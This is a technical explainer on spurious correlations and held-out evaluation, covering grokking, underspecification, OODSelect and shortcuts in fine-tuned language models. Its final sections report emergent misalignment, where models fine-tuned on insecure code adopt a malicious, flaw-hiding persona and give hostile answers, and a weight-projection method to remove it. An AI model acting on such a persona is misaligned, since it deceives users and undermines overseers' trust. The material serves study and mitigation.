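Developers normally set aside part of their labelled data before training and test the finished network on it. Because these held-out examples had no influence on the weights, they can show whether the network has memorised its training examples, which the training loss cannot. But developers usually pick them at random from the same source as the training set, so they do not show whether the network relies on a shortcut.

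### What a random split can detect

Suppose a set of bird pictures has two equally common classes, and the background agrees with the label in 95% of the pictures. The table gives the accuracy, in percent, of five rules that a network might learn. The first column covers the training pictures and the others cover new ones.

| Rule | Training set | Random split | Minority group | Background unrelated to label |
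|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised labels, guessing on new pictures | 100 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Background only | 95 | 95 | 0 | 50 |
| Background, plus memorised exceptions | 100 | 95 | 0 | 50 |
| Bird only, misjudged one time in twenty | 95 | 95 | 95 | 95 |
| Bird only, always judged correctly | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

A model that has only memorised its training pictures does poorly on a random held-out split. A model that classifies pictures by their background does about as well on that split as in training, because its accuracy on any set is the share of pictures in which background and label match, and a random split keeps that share roughly the same.

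A network that classifies images by their background and memorises the exceptions scores only five points lower on the random split than on the training set. The developer would probably attribute the drop to ordinary errors, because a network that uses only the bird and misclassifies one image in twenty would also score 95% on that split.

Holding out more data from the same source does not show whether a model relies on a spurious correlation. *Breaking Correlation Shift via Conditional Invariant Regularizer* (2022) proves that a model can have the lowest possible expected loss and nearly perfect accuracy on its source distribution and still fail on another. Likewise, in the shape and colour worlds, the colour rule scores equally well on a random split of their pooled data whether colour is core or spurious.

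A random split also misses a network's sensitivity to features that never predicted the label. *Understanding and Testing Generalization of Deep Networks on Out-of-Distribution Data* (2021) gives the example of a network trained only on pictures of people with black hair. Its confidence drops when everyone in the test pictures has grey hair. A random split would contain only people with black hair, so it would not reveal this weakness.

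### Grokking

Grokking, in which a network fits its training data early and generalises much later, is the clearest evidence that held-out data reveal something the training loss does not. Power, Burda and colleagues discovered it in small transformers, the type of network behind language models (*Grokking*, 2022). One task was division modulo 97, a form of arithmetic in which whole numbers wrap round after 96, as hours do on a clock. The network received each number as an abstract symbol, trained on a random half of all possible equations, and was tested on filling in the missing answers in the other half.

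The network reached almost perfect training accuracy within 1,000 steps. Its accuracy on the held-out equations barely improved before step 100,000 and took nearly a million steps to become almost perfect.

The held-out loss correctly measured how well the network generalised at each moment, but it was a poor guide to how well the network would generalise later. It rose from about step 100 to step 100,000 before it began to fall, so a developer watching it would have had good reason to stop training. Training for longer does not always lead to generalisation, however. For the operation $x^3 + xy^2 + y$ modulo 97, Power and colleagues found that networks memorised their training data but did not generalise within the training budget, even with 95% of the equations in the training set.

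Such long delays are unusual. In the same experiments, the training and held-out curves stayed closer together when the training set was larger. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) adds that grokking on other kinds of data has mostly required starting weights much larger than usual. But even if grokking is rare, a model with a training loss near zero may generalise perfectly or not at all.

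### Internal measures that change before test accuracy

The training loss is only one number, and other measurements of the same network may reveal more. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out how a small transformer adds two numbers modulo 113. It represents each number as a rotation about a circle and combines the two rotations. For each possible answer $c$, it then computes terms of the form

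$$\cos\left(\frac{2\pi k}{113}(a+b-c)\right),$$

which are largest when $c$ is the correct sum. With a single frequency $k$, some wrong answer would score 0.998 against 1 for the right one. The network adds up five frequencies, which makes the right answer stand out.

Once the researchers knew the mechanism, they could track its growth by measuring the loss after removing every frequency except those five, and again after removing only those five. Both measures changed steadily while test accuracy was still poor. The model first memorised the training answers, then formed the rotation mechanism alongside them. Test accuracy jumped only when weight decay removed the memorised answers. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) describes a similar delay in a simpler model, where leftover weight on nuisance features can keep test accuracy low even after the core weight has nearly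 reached its proper value.

So a network can contain a generalising mechanism before a held-out test detects it. But the researchers found the five frequencies by reverse-engineering a fully trained network that they already knew generalised. Researchers usually derive such progress measures from the completed mechanism, then apply them to earlier checkpoints (*Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026).

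These measures also don't always give much warning. In *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking*, Lin and Wang (2026) trained networks to decide whether two numbers have the same parity. The equivalent of Nanda's first measure began to improve only about 50 epochs before the test loss did.

A different probe detected a change about 4,000 epochs before generalisation. Lin and Wang branched off copies of a network at many points in training, raised or lowered the weight decay for 500 epochs, and then restored it. Early in the plateau, the size of the adjustment had no consistent effect. Later, while test accuracy was still at chance, a larger increase reliably brought generalisation forward and a larger decrease delayed it. But the researchers could see this pattern only after each copy reached a set accuracy on held-out data. They also studied only runs that eventually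 generalised, and 177 of the 1,000 they screened on this task reached 95% test accuracy. The probe can therefore date a change in runs known to generalise, but nobody has shown that it can predict which runs will do so.

*Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (Xu, 2026) reports a more general signal, based on how much the order of successive gradient updates matters. This signal rose well before generalisation in modular arithmetic, a bracket-matching task and a task of translating commands into actions. A second candidate signal, based on how concentrated the weights' movement was in one direction, appeared before generalisation in the first two tasks but after it in the third.

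The most practical proposal concerns language models. Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, examined ten checkpoints of OLMoE, a model with 7 billion weights that sends each input through some of its specialised subnetworks, called experts. On text the model had already learned to predict well, they measured how much the sequence of experts differed between inputs and how smoothly it changed from layer to layer. Both measures use only training text. Across four subject areas, their correlations with benchmark accuracy were between 0.92 and 0.99 in absolute value. The training loss's correlation with accuracy ranged from −0.07 to 0.79, but it would have to be strongly negative for the loss to be a useful guide.

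Li and colleagues computed these correlations from at most ten checkpoints, using only those after accuracy had begun its sustained rise. Any quantity that changes steadily during training would correlate strongly with accuracy over that period. The measures may well be useful, but the evidence would be stronger if the measures had predicted when accuracy would start to rise, or which of several models would do best.

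Internal measures of this kind could at best replace a random held-out split. They track the change from memorised details to structure that examples share, and a network learning to classify birds by background would presumably go through the same change. The argument from the two worlds still applies to these measures because they are calculated from a training run.

### Equal scores, different behaviour

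Two networks with the same score on a random held-out split can still behave differently. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many models with equally good held-out performance. Which model it returns then depends on details such as the random seed, which nobody chooses for its effect on later behaviour.

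They distinguish this from cases where high accuracy requires the spurious feature. In the shape world, for instance, any method that selects for the best held-out score will favour colour. But in MNIST-CIFAR, a network that used only the vehicles would get the same perfect score as one that used only the digits, so the score gives no reason to prefer either.

D'Amour and colleagues looked for underspecification by training models that differed only in arbitrary choices, such as the seed, and comparing them on stress tests, which check behaviour that a random split does not. They describe stratified, shifted and contrastive stress tests. Waterbirds already includes the first two, because accuracy by group is a stratified test and the balanced test set is a shifted one. A contrastive test would show the network the same bird on both backgrounds and check whether the network's answer changes.

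"Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning" reports underspecification in every application it examined, including computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records. Models with similar held-out scores got worse by different amounts on the stress tests, a sign that the training data had not determined which model to choose.

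Networks with the same held-out accuracy can differ greatly in accuracy on data from a new source. Camelyon17 is a set of microscope images of tissue from several hospitals, used for tumour detection. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) tested networks on images from a hospital absent from training. Among networks with 95% accuracy on held-out images from the training hospitals, accuracy at the new hospital ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%. The variation remained after they averaged each type of model over ten training runs, so the random seed was not the only cause.

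### Accuracy on the line

Miller and colleagues found that in-distribution accuracy often predicts out-of-distribution accuracy very well. They trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to large image networks, and plotted each model's accuracy on a random split against its accuracy on data from another source. On many pairs of datasets the points lay close to a straight line. This pattern is now known as "accuracy on the line", and Camelyon17 was one of the exceptions to it.

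The line appears when both accuracies are plotted on a probit scale, which stretches differences near 0% and 100%. On this scale 50% becomes 0, 84.1% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. If every model scores 0.5 lower on this scale on the new data, for example, a model with 97.7% accuracy in distribution gets 93.3%, and one with 84.1% gets 69.1%. Both lose accuracy, but the better model stays ahead.

An $R^2$ of 1 would mean that all models lie exactly on the line.

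| Training source | New data | Models | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, a re-collection of similar photographs | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2, a re-collection of similar photographs | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | later images, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife cameras, pretrained models | cameras at new locations | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife cameras, models trained from scratch | cameras at new locations | 63 | 0.536 |

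Where the line holds, a developer can use a random split to choose the best model for the new conditions, but not to estimate its accuracy there. Some researchers also concluded that harmful spurious correlations are uncommon in practice. They reasoned that if relying on spurious features raised in-distribution accuracy and lowered it elsewhere, the best models on the random split should sometimes do worst on new data, which rarely seemed to happen.

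That conclusion does not follow, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose network A relies heavily on the background and gets 99.5% of majority examples right but only 40% of minority examples. Network B relies more on the bird and gets 97% of majority examples and 85% of minority examples right. Their overall accuracy depends on the share of minority examples in the test set.

| Minority share of test set | Network A | Network B |
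|---|---|---|
| 2% | 98.3% | 96.8% |
| 5% | 96.5% | 96.4% |
| 15% | 90.6% | 95.2% |
| 50% | 69.8% | 91.0% |

Network A scores higher on any test set in which less than about 5.3% of the examples are from the minority group. A new dataset with only a slightly larger share of minority examples than the training source would therefore preserve most rankings, however much the models relied on the background. Rankings also hold if the models differ mainly in general skill, because a better network then does better on both groups. A straight line can mean that the shift is mild or that the models all rely on the shortcut to a similar degree.

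*Understanding out-of-distribution accuracies through quantifying difficulty of test samples* (2022) scores each test image by how strongly it resembles classes other than its own. An image of another object against the sea, for example, may resemble images of ships. Shifted datasets contained more images that strongly resembled other classes, which accounted for much of the drop in accuracy.

### Datasets where better models do worse

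In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) looked for real cases where models with higher in-distribution accuracy do worse out of distribution. They took ten networks that others had trained on Camelyon17 with different seeds, froze everything except the last layer, and retrained that layer for one to ten epochs. For most of the ten networks, the retrained classifiers that were more accurate on the training hospitals tended to be less accurate on the new one.

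The differences in in-distribution accuracy were small, so the researchers also trained classifiers in groups of 24, with a penalty that pushed members of a group to respond to different features. These classifiers covered a wider range of accuracy and made the pattern obvious. In some sets, accuracy at the training hospitals and at the new hospital rose together up to a point, after which further gains at the training hospitals came with losses at the new one.

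In-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy were also inversely related, to different extents, in four of five other datasets. One was Waterbirds, where a developer who kept the epoch with the best accuracy on a random held-out split would have made a poor choice for out-of-distribution accuracy.

Earlier studies could have missed such cases because of how they chose their models. When Teney and colleagues kept only the classifiers trained for ten epochs and plotted all ten sets together, the inverse trend disappeared. The points formed a vertical band, with similar in-distribution accuracy but widely varying out-of-distribution accuracy. Some studies go further and keep only the models with the best held-out score, which removes the models that could reveal a trade-off.

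For a linear model, adding a spurious feature provably lowers the in-distribution loss, but it raises the out-of-distribution loss if the feature's relation to the label changes enough. The colour rule in Colored MNIST is an extreme case.

These results conflict less with those of Miller and colleagues than they seem to, because the two papers tested different kinds of shift. Miller's team found that longer training moved CIFAR-10 models along the line when they were tested on CIFAR-10.2, a fresh collection of similar photographs. Teney's team found that longer training moved Camelyon17 classifiers away from the line, but their test images came from a new hospital, with different stains and imaging equipment. Neither paper shows how common each pattern is in practice, and Teney and colleagues say the frequency of inverse patterns is hard to estimate. A developer with only a random split does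 not know which pattern to expect.

### How label noise can reverse the relation

Wrong labels in the training data can turn the relation between accuracy on data from the same source and accuracy under new conditions from positive to negative. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, explain this with a linear classifier whose inputs include a few core features and many nuisance features unrelated to the label. To fit a mislabelled example, the classifier has to go against the core features, so it puts small weights on nuisance features that single that example out. Each weight does little harm on data from the same source, but if new conditions shift many nuisance features at once, the small effects can add up to a wrong answer.

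Their theorem makes this precise. Let $m$ be the number of nuisance features that the classifier uses, with weights between $\tau$ and $M$ in size. The new conditions shift each of these features by a random amount with spread $\sigma$, and on average the shifts push against the weights by at least $\gamma$. If $C$ is the highest score that the classifier gives any example it labels positive, and $C$ is at most $m\tau\gamma$, each such example gets a negative score after the shift with probability at least

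$$1 - e^{-\Gamma}, \qquad \Gamma = \frac{m\,(\tau\gamma - C/m)^2}{2\sigma^2M^2}.$$

With weights of 0.1, an average push of 0.2, a spread of 1 and a highest score of 1, the guaranteed minimum error rate is 39% for 100 nuisance features and 99.8% for 400.

The theorem gives a lower bound on the error under new conditions for a classifier that already has these weights. Another result gives an example in which fitting noisier labels makes the classifier more sensitive to nuisance features. The evidence that in-distribution accuracy can rise while out-of-distribution accuracy falls comes from experiments. In simulations of the linear model, adding training data always improved in-distribution accuracy, but with noisy labels it reduced out-of-distribution accuracy, because the classifier had more mislabelled examples to fit and used more nuisance features to fit them.

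The researchers saw the same reversal in trained networks. On a version of Colored MNIST, in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy rose together when few labels were wrong, and moved in opposite directions when many were. They also fine-tuned more than 400 networks on satellite images in which the region was correlated with the label. With a label-noise probability of 0.5, the two accuracies were inversely related among networks that fitted every training example. The relation was positive without noise, and weaker but still positive among networks that did not fully fit the noisy labels.

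The experiment used far more noise than a carefully labelled dataset would contain, so it shows what can happen rather than what usually does. In the experiment, the spurious correlation alone did not reverse the relation. Memorisation and shortcuts can make each other worse, even though a random split treats them very differently.

### OODSelect

Even when accuracy on the line holds for a new dataset as a whole, it can fail on a large part of it. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, developed a method called OODSelect to search for such parts:

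1. Train hundreds or thousands of varied models on the original data and measure each one's accuracy on a random split.
2. Run every model on the new dataset and record which examples it classifies correctly.
3. Choose a number $S$, and search for the $S$ new examples on which the models' accuracy has the lowest correlation with their in-distribution accuracy.

Checking every possible selection would take far too long. The method instead gives each new example $j$ a weight $s_j$ between 0 and 1 and uses gradient descent to minimise

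$$\operatorname{corr}\bigl(\text{acc}_{\text{ID}},\ \text{acc}_{\text{OOD}}(s)\bigr) + \lambda\Bigl(S - \sum_j s_j\Bigr)^2.$$

The second term keeps the total weight close to $S$, and $\lambda$ sets how strictly. The researchers chose the examples with one set of models and measured the correlation with another, so the result can't be a quirk of the models used in the search.

The paper counts a correlation of −0.3 or lower as a reversal. The table gives the largest selection that met this threshold in each dataset, with shares rounded as in the paper.

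| New data | Examples | Largest selection with a reversal | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS (sketches of objects) | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |
| Terra Incognita (wildlife camera at a new site) | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 35,000 | 25% |
| VLCS (objects from another photo collection) | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 | 40% |
| CivilComments (toxic comments) | 52,823 | 25,000 | 50% |
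| Chest X-rays from another hospital system | 71,433 | 55,000 | 75% |

For the chest X-rays, the correlation was 0.86 over the whole dataset and −0.60 over the selected 55,000. Three quarters of a dataset can show the opposite trend from the whole if the remaining quarter changes by much more in the other direction. For example, if a stronger model is 2 points less accurate than a weaker one on 77% of the images but 20 points more accurate on the other 23%, its average accuracy is about 3 points higher.

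Marzyeh Ghassemi, a co-author, put the result more dramatically, telling MIT News that the best average model "could be the worst model for 6-75 percent of the new data" (Jarvis, 2026, *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*). Those percentages are the shares in the table. A negative correlation means that better models tended to do worse on the selected examples, not that the best model did worst. At a correlation of −0.3, in-distribution accuracy accounts for only about 9% of the variation between models on those examples.

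An algorithm that searches for a reversal might find one unrelated to shortcuts. Mislabelled test examples, for instance, could produce one, because better models would disagree with the wrong labels more often. Salaudeen and colleagues therefore tried other ways of selecting examples. Random selections kept the strong positive correlation, while the correlation was near zero on the examples that models most often got wrong, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the reversals. Selections of different sizes overlapped more than chance would predict. The main finding also held when the search and the final measurement used different families of network, although the correlations changed in strength.

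These checks make it likely that the selections reflect something systematic, but they do not identify the spurious features. In the X-rays, certain pleural conditions, which affect the lining of the lungs, were somewhat more common in the selection than in the whole dataset (68% compared with 61%), but this does not show what the networks were using. Automatically generated descriptions for the photograph datasets, such as "motion blur" and "extreme weather conditions", were too inconsistent to show this either.

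The results undermine the conclusion that harmful shortcuts are absent when accuracy on the line holds, but they don't show how often that conclusion is wrong. According to the preprint, the positive correlation is "often" an artefact of averaging over varied examples, while the NeurIPS proceedings version says only that it "can be" one. OODSelect also needs labelled data from the new setting, so a developer can't use it to predict the failure from the original data alone.

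### Making a held-out set informative

To expose a shortcut, a held-out set must contain examples that break the spurious relation, and the developer must look at those examples separately or make them common enough to affect the average. A random split often contains such examples. With an agreement rate of 0.95, about 50 of 1,000 held-out pictures are exceptions. With a rate of 0.999, it would take 50,000 pictures to get as many, and with a rate of 1, no random split would contain any.

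Averaging over the held-out set loses most of the information in these exceptions. If a network classifies birds purely by background, every mistake it makes on a random split will be a bird against a background unusual for its class. Someone who looked through the mistakes might well notice this, but would still have to judge whether the background should matter.

A developer who suspects a particular feature can test it by changing that feature and keeping the rest of the input the same. This needs few examples and works even when the agreement rate in the original data is 1. But it only tests features that the developer already suspects.

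Sampling widely requires less guesswork. A developer can hold out whole sources, such as every picture from certain cameras or hospitals, instead of random pictures. This can reveal any feature whose relation to the label differs at those sources, including features nobody had thought of. The OODSelect results show that the developer should still look beyond the average. Features whose relation to the label is the same at every available source remain untested.

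Held-out results also become less informative when developers use them to choose a network. If a developer keeps the network that does best on the held-out sources, as researchers do when they tune methods with group-labelled validation data, its high accuracy there is partly a result of the selection. This is one reason Teney and colleagues recommend tracking performance on several distributions. A network chosen for its accuracy on birds with swapped backgrounds could still depend on a photographer's signature that was present in every test set.

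## Spurious features in fine-tuned language models and trained agents

Most of the networks described so far learned their task from a single labelled dataset. By contrast, developers pretrain a language model to predict text from a very large and varied collection, then fine-tune it on a much smaller set of examples of the behaviour they want. The pretrained model can already recognise grammar, subject matter, tone and many other features, so fine-tuning largely determines which of these features trigger which behaviour.

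Pretraining also changes what we can learn from a training run. In the two-worlds argument, a run depended only on the training set $D$ and a random seed $s$. Fine-tuning starts from pretrained weights $w_0$, so the run becomes $F(D, s, w_0)$, and $w_0$ carries information from other data. For example, two features that always occur together in the fine-tuning set may occur separately in the pretraining text.

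Pretraining may also help a model separate core features from spurious ones. Liu, Dong and Lei (2025) assume this in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, their theory of how a strong pretrained model learns from a weaker model's labels. With enough of these labels, the strong model outperforms its teacher if the minority group makes up the same share of both models' data, but it may not if the shares differ. They confirmed these predictions on image benchmarks such as Waterbirds, but not on language models.

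### Sentence templates tied to subject areas

*Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar et al., 2025) tests whether language models associate a subject area with the grammatical form of its sentences. A model that answers "France" to "Where is Paris located?" may give the same answer to the nonsensical "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which has a similar grammatical form. The model could also do this because it has memorised that Paris goes with France, so the paper includes an experiment designed to separate the two explanations.

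They fine-tuned OLMo-2, a family of open language models, on 21,606 synthetic examples covering 17 relations, such as a place's country or a work's genre. Each relation had its own sentence template, a fixed sequence of parts of speech. The neutral wording stated only that two things were associated. The test put each pair of names into either its relation's template or one from another subject area, and also varied the words. The table gives the share of correct answers for the instruction-tuned models.

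| Wording | 1B, own template | 1B, other | 7B, own template | 7B, other | 13B, own template | 13B, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.92 | 0.51 | 0.94 | 0.40 |
| Synonyms | 0.91 | 0.40 | 0.91 | 0.43 | 0.93 | 0.42 |
| Antonyms | 0.90 | 0.41 | 0.90 | 0.49 | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| Random words of the same classes | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| Paraphrase | 0.53 | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.84 | 0.50 |

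When the template came from another subject area, accuracy roughly halved, and the largest model did no better than the smallest. A model that had simply memorised the pairs would have done equally well with either template. Replacing key words with their antonyms made almost no difference, but random words of the right classes made accuracy collapse, so the models were not relying on the sequence of word classes alone. They apparently needed a fluent sentence that resembled the training sentences.

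The result shows that fine-tuning can create such a dependence, but the experiment's design made it almost unavoidable. The wording was neutral, so the template, with an agreement rate of 1, was the best clue to which relation a sentence was about.

The evidence from models already in use is weaker. Shaib and colleagues tested several on tasks from FlanV2, a public collection of instructions built from fixed templates. When they replaced words with synonyms in a sentiment task, OLMo-2-7B scored 0.85 with "in-domain" templates and 0.48 with "cross-domain" ones, while GPT-4o scored 0.69 and 0.36. However, they counted a template as in-domain for an example if the model had answered correctly with its original wording. Some of the gap comes from this sorting, because a model that is merely sensitive to phrasing would tend to repeat its successes and failures when a few words change. They could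 not confirm that GPT-4o had trained on FlanV2. The paper also reports that templates can affect whether a model refuses a request.

### Accidental features of post-training data

Tülu 3, an open model built on Llama 3.1, offers better evidence about real training data because its developers released all of it. When a maths problem has two numbered parts, Tülu 3 tends to end its solution with "I hope it is correct". Jiang, Sun and colleagues (*Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, 2026) found this behaviour by searching the training data for unexpected correlations between prompts and responses. They traced the phrase to a formatting instruction given to the model that generated the maths examples. The behaviour also partly carried over to coding problems with several parts and a named character, while the ordinary Llama 3.1 chat model never used the phrase.

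*Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) reports the correlation in more than 100,000 training examples. The phrase appeared in 93% of responses to two-part problems. The coherent gradients hypothesis would predict that a model learns a pattern shared by so many examples. To test the cause, Murray and colleagues trained models on varying numbers of these examples, with and without the phrase. Models fine-tuned without the phrase never used it, and adding examples without it made it rarer.

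The phrase is harmless, but other accidental features reduce accuracy. In one of Tülu 3's maths datasets, 23% of prompts contain LaTeX, a notation for typesetting formulas, compared with 0.07% in the other maths datasets. 65% of the dataset's responses use SymPy, a Python library for algebra. Tülu 3 can't run Python, so it sometimes makes up SymPy's output. When the researchers added LaTeX to maths problems without changing their meaning, Tülu 3's use of SymPy rose by 50% and its accuracy fell. They also rewrote 1,500 reasoning questions in the style of Tülu 3's data-extraction examples, which ask for very short answers. Tülu 3's responses became 70% shorter on average and its accuracy dropped by 14%. Qwen2-7B, a model trained on different data, hardly changed.

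A very small part of the training data can have a noticeable effect if it contains no exceptions to a spurious pattern. About 250 of Tülu 3's roughly 940,000 training examples ask when someone invented something they did not invent, and the response corrects the mistake. In these examples, the form of the question perfectly predicted a rejection, and the model learned to reject true claims in the same form, such as that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. Removing these examples reduced the problem, as did adding questions of the same form about true inventions, which serve as minority examples. Removing the rest of the dataset that the 250 examples came from, which teaches the model to contradict users when appropriate, also made false rejections less common.

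Such habits generally persisted through later training. Tülu 3's developers followed fine-tuning with preference training and then with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. These stages strengthened some habits and weakened others. The habits also appeared in all three model sizes, from 8 billion to 405 billion weights.

Murray and colleagues found similar failures in commercial models. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered that "5+8=13" is incorrect and then gave 13 as the correct answer. It also said no every time to "Does 2+5=7?" but never to "Can 2+5=7?". The training data for these models are private, so the cause is inferred from Tülu 3. The researchers found many of the failures with an automated search designed to provoke them, so its success rates don't show how often users would see them. Adding Anthropic's published system prompts, the standing instructions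 that come before a conversation, greatly reduced the failures in Claude models.

These cases differ from Waterbirds because there is no label for what the model should have done. Fine-tuning data contain examples of a behaviour in some situations but rarely include situations where the model should not behave that way. A feature of those situations counts as spurious only because the developers intended a limit on the behaviour that they never put into the data.

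### Measuring which of two features a classifier adopts

If two features of a text predict a label equally well, pretraining may determine which one a fine-tuned model uses. Experiments in 2026 tested this with 37 features, including language, tone, the presence of code and whether a passage contains lies. For each pair of features, the small language model Qwen3-1.7B learned to separate two classes that differed in both, such as Spanish code and English prose. The experiments then tested the model on the missing combinations, Spanish prose and English code. In this example, the model had learned to separate the texts by language rather than by whether they were code.

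Across 1,326 such contests, a single number per feature, called its strength, predicted most of the results. If features $A$ and $B$ have strengths $s_A$ and $s_B$, the model's average preference for $A$ on the conflicting examples, measured in log-odds, is roughly

$$s_A - s_B.$$

Strengths estimated from all the other pairs predicted the winner of a left-out pair 92.4% of the time. The ranking was similar in other model families. Language and "leetspeak", which replaces letters with digits, were among the strongest features. Lying, harmfulness and sycophancy (agreeing with users even when they are wrong) were among the weakest. A classifier meant to detect lies could therefore easily learn another feature that happened to accompany lies in its training data. In a 27-billion-parameter model, harmfulness was considerably stronger and the other safety-related features were somewhat stronger.

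For a simpler classifier, it is clear where the strengths come from. A linear probe leaves the language model unchanged and fits a linear rule to its internal activations. Suppose feature $A$ shifts the average activation by $+\mathbf a$ or $-\mathbf a$, and $B$ shifts it by $+\mathbf b$ or $-\mathbf b$. The training classes then have averages $\mathbf a + \mathbf b$ and $-(\mathbf a + \mathbf b)$, so a simple probe measures activations along $\mathbf a + \mathbf b$. Its score for a conflicting example is

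$$(\mathbf a + \mathbf b)\cdot(\mathbf a - \mathbf b) = \lVert\mathbf a\rVert^2 - \lVert\mathbf b\rVert^2.$$

The probe relies on whichever feature moves the activations further, and the effect grows with the square of that distance. The same happened in the logistic regression when the spurious feature's scale doubled, but here pretraining set the scales. Fine-tuned models followed this rule less closely.

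A developer can also give a language model information that the examples lack by stating the task in words. For example, adding an instruction to classify passages by how many figures they contain usually moved a fine-tuned model towards that feature, but hardly affected the probe. Training on a third combination of features, labelled by the weaker feature, led to correct labels on the fourth combination in 69% of cases, but consistently failed when the features differed greatly in strength.

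These results are exploratory. AI agents ran most of the experiments, and the researcher checked the designs and spot-checked the results but did not review the code in detail. Feature strength also doesn't predict the outcome when two features are almost equally strong, because about 40% of those fine-tuning runs ended with a model that gave the same answer to nearly every input.

### Emergent misalignment

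Fine-tuning can also change behaviour far outside the subject of the training examples. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models on code with security flaws and found that the models then gave harmful or hostile answers to unrelated questions, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. It did not appear after training on secure code, or on insecure code framed as educational.

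Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, explain this as a learned correlation between a task and a persona. The task is writing insecure code. The persona is that of someone hiding flaws on purpose, which the way the data were made gave to every example. A pretrained model can write in many voices, so they express the probability of a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ as a sum over personas $p$:

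$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_p P(y \mid x, p)\,P(p \mid x).$$

Fine-tuning on the insecure code raises the probability of the malicious persona for all prompts, so the model may answer even a question about cooking as that persona. In the educational version, the code is still insecure but the persona is a teacher, so the same process leads to harmless answers.

### Finding the persona in the weight update

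Gilligan-Lee and colleagues argue that the persona leaves a trace in the weights that researchers can find without knowing what to look for. They use LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that keeps the pretrained weights fixed and learns a small correction $\Delta W$ to each weight matrix. This correction is roughly the sum of the examples' gradients (up to sign and scale), which they split into parts:

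$$g_i = \alpha_i\,u_S v_S^\top + \mu_T + \xi_i.$$

The first term is the persona. The vector $v_S$ picks out what the persona responds to, $u_S$ is the change it makes to the output, and $\alpha_i$ is its strength in example $i$. The second term, $\mu_T$, is the average contribution of the task, and $\xi_i$ is the variation between examples. The method makes three assumptions:

1. **Coherence.** Every example pushes towards the persona in the same direction, with only the strength varying.
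2. **Task complexity.** The task's contribution spreads over many directions, because insecure code includes many different flaws, such as hard-coded passwords and buffer overflows.
3. **Surprise.** The persona's contribution is much larger than the task's, because the pretrained model did not expect this persona to accompany this task.

The argument depends mostly on the third assumption. Text to which a model assigns low probability has high loss and produces large gradients. The pretrained model can already write code, so the task itself adds less to the loss. The model assigns low probability to the author of every piece of code hiding malicious intent, and safety training has made such a persona even less likely. It assigns higher probability to a teacher explaining insecure code, which would account for the educational result. That comparison supports the assumption only indirectly,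 because it measures the models' behaviour rather than the size of their gradients.

Under these assumptions, the strongest direction in $\Delta W$ is approximately the persona. If $u_1$ and $v_1$ are the top singular vectors of $\Delta W$, the theorem guarantees

$$|u_1\cdot u_S|\;|v_1 \cdot v_S| \ \ge\ 1 - \frac{2\lVert\mu_T\rVert}{\bar\alpha\sqrt{r}} - \varepsilon_N.$$

Here $\bar\alpha$ is the persona's average strength, $r$ is the number of directions over which the task spreads about equally, and $\varepsilon_N$ shrinks as the number of examples grows. A value of 1 means a perfect match. With very many examples, the guarantee is 0.92 if the persona is five times as strong as the task and $r$ is 25. If the persona is only as strong as the task and $r$ is 4, the guarantee is 0, which is uninformative.

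For two of the three experiments, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues report how strong the strongest direction was relative to the next one. The ratio averaged 2.3 for the medical data and 2.8 for the financial data. Both gaps are clear but not large. By the paper's more general theorem, a ratio of 2.3 is too small to guarantee that the direction found is within about 26 degrees of the true one. The main evidence that this direction represents the persona comes from training that avoids it.

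### GRASP

GRASP, the paper's remedy, first fine-tunes the model in the ordinary way and records the strongest direction $u v^\top$ in each correction $\Delta W$. It then discards the corrections and fine-tunes again from the pretrained weights, removing that direction from every gradient:

$$g \leftarrow g - \langle g,\, u v^\top\rangle\, u v^\top.$$

The brackets measure how much of the gradient lies along the direction. Other methods delete a direction from the model's activations, which can damage abilities that depend on it. GRASP keeps what the pretrained model stored along that direction and only stops fine-tuning from adding to it.

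Gilligan-Lee and colleagues tested GRASP on insecure code, bad medical advice and Reddit posts about personal finance, 70% of which leaned politically right. For the first two, they measured misaligned answers to unrelated questions, excluding incoherent ones. For the third, they measured the probability of a right-leaning response on political topics such as immigration.

| Training data | Unwanted effect, ordinary fine-tuning | Unwanted effect, GRASP | Task score, ordinary fine-tuning | Task score, GRASP |
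|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 4.0% | 0.0% | 93.9% | 92.3% |
| Bad medical advice | 2.7% | 0.5% | 2.28 out of 5 | 2.28 out of 5 |
| Financial posts | 0.473 | 0.397 | 0.77 out of 5 | 0.99 out of 5 |

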